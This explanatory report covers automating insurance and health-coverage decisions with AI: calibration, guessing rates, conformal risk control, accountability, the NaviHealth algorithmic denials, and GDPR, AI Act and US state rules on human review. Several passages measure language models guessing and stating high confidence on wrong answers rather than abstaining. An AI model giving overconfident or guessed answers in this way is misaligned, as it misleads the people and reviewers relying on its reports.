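When a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero, a one-point penalty for wrong answers means the model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. A nine-point penalty raises that threshold to 90%. An insurer would want the 90% threshold if a wrong decision does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, but the usual scoring trains models to use the 50% threshold or never to abstain.

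Scoring only the answer also harms calibration. A guess with 99% confidence gets the same score as one with 55%, so training doesn't correct overconfidence. A scoring rule that includes the confidence can fix this. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is right 55% of the time gets its lowest average penalty by stating 55%.

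In the photograph study, the four models chose "unsure" in only nine of 5,600 judgements, while people did so in 5.4% of theirs. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when it rated it 7. People became more accurate as their confidence rose, and were right 82% of the time at the highest level.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because six out of seven of the images they judged were fake, and they confidently called many of those real, while people saw equal numbers of real and fake images. Calibration depends on the mix of cases as well as on the model, so the same models would look much better in an insurer's pipeline, where most photographs are real. GPT-5.1 missed about 68% of the fakes, but if only 2% of photographs were fake, just 1.4% of the images it called real would be fake, and its confidence in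 that verdict would be reasonable.

The models' answers also contained more information than their stated confidence suggested. Tan and colleagues combined each verdict with its confidence to rank the images from most to least likely to be fake. The ranking based on answers from Google's Gemini 3 Flash placed a fake above a real image 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. An insurer could correct a model's scores by comparing its past scores with audited results, as the economists did with GPT-4o's scores in the fact-checking experiment.

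Correcting a model's confidence scores won't help if they are the same for right and wrong decisions. When Qwen3-Next wrongly rejected a good restaurant, its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100, compared with 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Google's Gemma 3 was almost 16 points less confident when it was wrong. Sending low-confidence cases to a person would therefore catch some of Gemma's wrongful rejections but hardly any of Qwen's.

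### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses hard factual questions about subjects such as law, health and business to measure how often models guess. Its hallucination rate is the number of questions a model answered wrongly, divided by the number it answered wrongly, answered partially or didn't answer.

| Model | Guessing rate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | November 2026 |
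| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | October 2026 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | October 2026 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% | October 2026 |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the firm's November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

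These rates measure wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says that GPT-5.5 had a guessing rate of 86% on an earlier version of the test. It also had the highest accuracy, answering 57% of the questions correctly. It was therefore wrong on 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of all the questions.

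The firm's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Two of the models in the table, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5, scored 54 and 48 respectively. Combined with their guessing rates, those scores imply roughly the following results for every 1,000 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 653 | 173 | 173 |
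| Gemini 4 Carbon | 586 | 46 | 369 |

Claude Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives almost four times as many wrong answers. In a pipeline that acts on the model's answers and sends the questions it doesn't answer to people, Gemini 4 Carbon lets through far fewer errors but leaves people with about twice as much work. An organisation that compared the two only on accuracy would choose Claude Opus 5.5, which is the worse choice if errors have serious consequences and people are available to do the extra work.

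Guessing rates can also change quickly between models. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the 40 models in the first round of tests gave more right answers than wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. So language models can avoid a high guessing rate. The September figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because the firm removed the easiest questions in October.

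The test leaves out much of what matters in a claims pipeline. According to bb.lv, the models have to answer without searching the web or using other tools, whereas a model deciding claims can open the file. The questions test knowledge of the world, so a low rate doesn't show that a model will detect a missing invoice or avoid inventing a cause of damage. The test also measures how often a model abstains when it should, but not whether its stated probabilities are accurate. An insurer would get more relevant evidence by removing the invoice from some old claims and counting how often the model decides them anyway.

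### Guarantees, and when they lapse

An insurer can turn a model's confidence into a limit on errors, even if the confidence isn't calibrated. A statistical method called conformal risk control does this with a sample of audited claims. Suppose the insurer wants at most 1% of all its claims to be both decided by the model alone and wrong. It has the model decide 999 past claims, and auditors establish which decisions were right. It then ranks the claims by the model's confidence and looks for the lowest cut-off that satisfies

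(k + 1)/(999 + 1) ≤ 0.01,

where k is the number of wrong decisions above the cut-off. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next claim is an error too. The cut-off can therefore include up to nine wrong decisions. From then on, the model decides the claims above it and people decide the rest.

If new claims resemble the audited ones, the chance that the model will decide the next claim alone and get it wrong is at most 1%, however poor its confidence scores are. Poor scores leave more claims for the insurer's staff to review. A model that is wrong on one claim in five at every level of confidence would reach its tenth error after about 50 claims, so it could decide only about 5% of all claims alone. If most of its errors were on the claims it was least sure of, it could decide many more. The economists' rule for automating confident cases differs in that it compares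 the model with a person and sets no limit on errors.

The 1% limit covers all claims, including those that people decide. If the model decides 40% of claims alone, the guarantee allows about 2.5% of those decisions to be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over different kinds of claim, so the model could make almost no errors on storm damage and get one burst-pipe claim in ten wrong while the total stayed within the limit. An insurer that wants the same protection for each kind of claim has to audit each kind separately and choose a cut-off for each, which takes many more audits.

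The guarantee no longer holds when new claims stop resembling the audited ones. A hard winter could bring many claims for frozen pipes, which were rare in the sample, or the insurer could change the wording of its policy. Fraudsters might learn which photographs the model accepts and send more of them. The guarantee also stops holding when the model is changed, since a newer version may give 95% confidence to claims that the old one gave 80%, even if it is more accurate overall. Errors that the auditors miss also make the limit less reliable.

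None of these changes necessarily lowers the model's stated confidence, so the insurer can't rely on that confidence to detect them. The insurer has to keep auditing a random sample of the claims that the model decides alone, including those with the highest stated confidence.

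## Whether accuracy is enough to justify authority

Suppose an insurer's audits show that its model makes fewer wrong decisions than any reviewer it could hire. Many people would still object to letting the model decide, even though accuracy alone favours it, because a low error rate across thousands of claims doesn't help a homeowner whose own claim is wrongly refused. That homeowner wants somebody to answer for the refusal, explain it and put it right, and nobody can sue a model or take away its licence.

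### What the human decision-maker is for

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) discusses what philosophers call a responsibility gap. The gap arises when nobody can tell who is responsible for a harm, because the software is opaque and many people helped to build and run it. Having a person decide each case seems to close the gap, because every outcome then has a named decision-maker.

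Keeping a human reviewer for the sake of accountability can make the results worse. If a model gets 2% of claims wrong, an insurer that keeps the reviewer from the earlier example accepts about ten more wrong decisions in every 1,000. Some people would accept that trade-off in a criminal court, but it is harder to justify to the ten additional homeowners whose claims are decided wrongly.

The homeowner may also be able to get what they want without a person approving each refusal. The insurer can pay the compensation, just as a manufacturer pays for a faulty boiler that no named employee approved. Individual responsibility still helps, because a doctor whose licence is at risk has a reason to resist an employer who wants more denials.

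A useful explanation names the facts and the policy term behind the refusal, so that the homeowner can send in the plumber's invoice if the facts are wrong. A model can write one, but the reasons it gives may not be those behind its decision. People also make up reasons afterwards. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight suggests storing the exact data, rules and recommendation behind each decision, so that an insurer can recreate it if someone challenges it. CureIS Healthcare, a vendor to health plans, produced the article and stands to gain from the idea, but software can keep such a record more reliably than a reviewer can remember a past case.

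A wrongful refusal can only be corrected by someone with the authority to overturn it. That person doesn't need to have made the original decision, and may judge it more fairly if they have no mistake of their own to defend. The homeowner's demands are therefore a good argument for giving people power over the pipeline, but a weaker argument for having a person approve every case.

### Frances Walter's nursing-home stay

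In June 2019, 85-year-old Frances Walter was in a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. The algorithm nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. On the 17th day, her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. STAT's investigation *Denied by AI* (2023), which drew on her records, reports that she was still in severe pain and could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help.

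More than a year passed before a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the company owed Walter thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment. In the meantime, she had to spend her life savings and enrol in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

The algorithm was predictive, not generative. It compared each patient with similar people in a database of 6 million and estimated a number of days, so Walter's case did not involve a hallucination. The case is relevant because people were involved between the estimate and the decision to stop paying. A medical director at NaviHealth, which managed nursing-home care for the insurer, cited the 16.6 days when finding that Walter no longer qualified for cover. The insurer stopped paying two days later. NaviHealth told STAT that it uses the tool to guide care, not to decide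 coverage.

Even a perfectly accurate average length of stay would have been a poor reason to stop paying. If stays are spread evenly around the average, about half of similar patients need longer. The reviewer's job was to notice those patients.

STAT's later articles, reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, suggest why reviewers might not have done so. After UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth in 2020, managers questioned staff who repeatedly asked for longer stays. By 2023 the company's target was to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, or about four hours for a 16.6-day stay. Former case managers said they could lose their jobs for missing it.

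Physicians still made the final decision. But when staff complained that one physician kept overturning recommendations for more care, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Several former employees thought the algorithm was useful and blamed the way the company applied it.

UnitedHealthcare says that only medical directors make coverage decisions, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. The families of two dead patients dispute this in a 2023 lawsuit. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents.

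If the company is right, its reviewers are responsible for serious mistakes. Huberty (2023), in *Testimony for the Health, Education, Labor & Pensions Subcommittee*, described an 81-year-old client, Jim, who was recovering from pneumonia while having chemotherapy. The algorithm predicted a stay of 14.2 to 17.8 days, and Jim received a denial on day 16. His records said that he could not swallow safely, had dangerously low oxygen levels and was "not safe to return home with wife". His family won on their second appeal. Huberty is a lawyer for patients and chose a striking case, but it shows that a person can make the final decision and still miss what is in the file. Mello (2024), in *Denial*, also treats insurance reviews as an example of people failing to provide the expected protection against error.

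### The moral crumple zone

A signature can also put the blame on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by the ethnographers' organisation EPIC, a moral crumple zone protects the technology by making the nearest human operator take the blame.

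Chiodo and colleagues apply the idea to a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an employee at the wheel to take over if needed. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her. It warned the employee only 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react. The employee had been looking down, allegedly at a phone.

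According to Chiodo and colleagues, the driver bore the criminal and civil liability, and the law did not hold the company accountable. Some of the blame seems fair, because the driver was supposed to watch the road without waiting for a warning. But Uber had designed a job in which a person had nothing to do for long periods and then had to react at once, and investigators also criticised its safety culture. Punishing the driver would not fix either problem. The Financial Times column in The Straits Times makes the same point about people who review AI, whose employers may blame them for failures that the system's design made likely.

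At NaviHealth, patients bore the harm of wrongful denials, while staff risked discipline for departing from the algorithm. A reviewer who could be fired for overruling the algorithm but faces no penalty for agreeing with it will usually agree. A reviewer's signature therefore makes someone accountable to the patient only if the signer is penalized at least as heavily for a wrongful denial as for a wrongful override.

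### Responsibility for the rules

Knight describes an alternative called "human in command". People set the rules, approve changes to them and decide the exceptions, while software handles the clear cases. If people also audit samples and hear appeals, someone is responsible for every decision, even though people don't approve each one.

The NaviHealth case is a good argument for this view. The company's most important human decision was probably to set the 1% target, which affected every patient whose stay it managed. The managers who set the target could have protected all of those patients, while a conscientious reviewer could have helped only a few, at some personal risk. Holding the managers responsible would place the blame on the people who had the most power to prevent the harm.

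However, this works only if wrong decisions have consequences for the people who set the rules. Huberty told the senators that when a patient wins at a federal hearing, the judge orders the insurer to pay what it already owed, and the practice continues.

Figures from the US health department's inspectors show how weak that incentive is. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to nursing facilities. PALTmed (2026) summarises the results for 19 companies. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the companies reversed 95% of those. So for every 1,000 denials, appeals overturned about 171, and 820 went unchallenged. If one in five of the unchallenged denials was wrong, 164 wrongful denials stood, nearly as many as appeals overturned. If an insurer that loses an appeal pays only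 what it already owed, it still keeps the money from all its other denials.

These figures are easy to misuse. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, but HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* explains that this figure is the share of challenged denials that patients got reversed.

Appeals can also be slow and difficult. Dolores Millam, another Wisconsin patient in the STAT series, could not put weight on her broken leg when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying in August 2020. The insurer and an outside reviewer both rejected her appeals before a judge ordered full payment in late November. By then, the bill had reached almost $40,000. The chief operating officer of a New York hospice hospital told STAT that some patients with three months to live faced an appeals process lasting up to two and a half years.

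An appeal after a refusal takes effect is enough for a homeowner who can wait a week for a cheque, provided the insurer pays compensation for the delay. But it does not help a patient who dies before the appeal is decided. When a delay could be fatal, the insurer could keep paying for treatment until the patient accepts the refusal or a person rejects the appeal. This would give human review to everyone who objects without requiring it for everyone else.

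Courts would also have to divide the blame among the vendor, the insurer and the reviewer. Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after being exposed by several employers. Nobody could prove whose asbestos was responsible, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within months, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover full damages from any one employer. The later rule would suit a wrongly refused homeowner better, because the insurer would have to pay in full and then argue with its vendor over the cost.

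### The law in December 2026

Laws in Europe and the United States differ on whether a person must act before the decision or only after a complaint. The table covers the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and two US state laws on health insurance, Arizona's HB 2175 and California's SB 1120.

| Law | Decisions covered | Review required | Approvals and refusals |
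|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions about people, with legal or similarly significant effects | Prohibits them, with exceptions; a person can usually demand human intervention where an exception applies | Same rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Uses listed as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring | People must be able to oversee the system effectively and override it | Same rule |
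| UK Act of 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Usually none beforehand; the person affected can demand human intervention | Same rule |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Health insurers' denials on grounds of medical necessity | A medical director reviews each denial and uses independent judgement | Covers denials only |
| California SB 1120 | Health insurers' decisions about medical necessity | A licensed clinician must make any decision to deny, delay or modify care | Software may still approve |

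Article 22's prohibition has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. An insurer might argue that automated refusals are necessary for its contract with the homeowner. If it succeeded, the machine could decide first, but the homeowner could still give their side, contest the outcome and ask for a person to intervene.

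The EU's Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself a "solely automated" decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a woman's score, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. Under the ruling, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone else issue the refusal. By the same reasoning, an insurer whose staff almost always followed a model's estimate could find that the estimate counted as the decision.

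The European Commission has tried to loosen Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would no longer treat the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments then removed the change from an early draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament's draft report of June 2026 also largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

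The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's summary of the GDPR changes, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, mentions no change to Article 22. Talks with the Parliament could begin only once it had agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the existing article still applies.

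The AI Act covers fewer decisions but describes oversight in more detail. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The Act also gives people the right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Its list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not settling an insurance claim for a ceiling.

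Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months, to December 2027, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026). Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the compromise reached in May changed the timetable, and the EU adopted the amendment on 29 June. So most employers and lenders probably have no oversight duty under the Act yet.

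The UK has moved furthest towards letting software decide first. Its 2025 Act replaced the national version of Article 22 with a general permission for automated decisions, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes a significant decision without "meaningful human involvement" must tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. In its AI guidance, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asks whether reviewers have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and whether they weigh it up or apply it routinely.

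The American state laws require human review only before a denial. According to Knight, Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, also forbids the medical director to rely solely on another source's recommendation. California's law, in force since 2025, requires the clinician to consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and it bars tools that rely solely on group data. Focusing on denials makes sense because they harm patients most, but software can still determine which requests reach the clinician.

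Neither state law would have protected Walter, because she had Medicare Advantage, where federal rules override most state insurance law. The federal government issued a rule for those plans in 2023. According to an analysis by Oliva, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026), the rule leaves important questions open, including how much independence a human reviewer must have to override a model. NaviHealth's staff complained about this same issue.

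### Real review or only its form

Chiodo and colleagues use ideas from the theory of computation to sort human involvement into three types. They treat the person as an "oracle", an outside source that a program can consult. A question to the person is "real" only if different answers can lead to different results.

In trivial monitoring, the program sends the person no real questions, and the person can only let it finish or stop it. In endpoint action, the program does its work, then sends the person one real question and outputs the answer. In involved interaction, the program sends the person several real questions and uses each answer as it continues.

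For the burst-pipe claim, trivial monitoring would let a handler stop the refusal letter but not change it. Endpoint action would let the handler choose between paying, refusing and investigating. In involved interaction, the model might prompt the handler about the cause of the leak before applying the exclusion, and about the cost before calculating a payment.

Chiodo and colleagues conclude that trivial monitoring does not satisfy the GDPR or the AI Act, whose guidance and wording call for "meaningful" or "effective" oversight. They say regulators currently accept endpoint action as meaningful. They would still prefer the law to require involved interaction, because a person who sees only a finished result may be unable to tell whether the system relied on something it shouldn't have, such as a claimant's religion.

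They also point out that when a person and a program have exchanged many questions and answers, it becomes hard to tell whose contribution caused a bad result. A single approval at the end makes responsibility much easier to assign, but the person approving knows least about how the system reached its answer, which weakens the case for signatures.

The argument for involved interaction is theoretical. Chiodo and colleagues did not measure whether more questions lead to fewer errors, and they accept that long exchanges can tire people and hide superficial engagement. A handler who has to answer 20 questions about each claim may click through the questions as quickly as Cigna's doctors signed off on denials.

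Those doctors also show the limits of classifying reviews by type. If they could approve or deny each claim, their reviews counted as endpoint action, but they worked too fast for that to make much difference. Chiodo and colleagues describe the same problem in the SCHUFA case, where they say automation bias had turned endpoint action back into trivial monitoring. The SCHUFA test is useful because it depends on how strongly the lender relied on the score in practice. Arizona's requirement of "independent medical judgment" could work the same way, but only if regulators check what the medical directors actually do.

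A regulator could start by counting overrides. Suppose a model gets 1% of its refusals wrong and reviewers catch half of those errors. In 1,000 refusals, they should overturn about five, and the chance of overturning none is below 1%. If a company's reviewers never overrule the model, either the model is very accurate or the reviewers aren't really checking its decisions. The regulator could plant a few errors to find out which. It should also ask how long reviewers spend on each case and what performance targets they have. NaviHealth's organisation chart would have shown that a physician made every final decision, but not that its case managers had to meet a 1% target.
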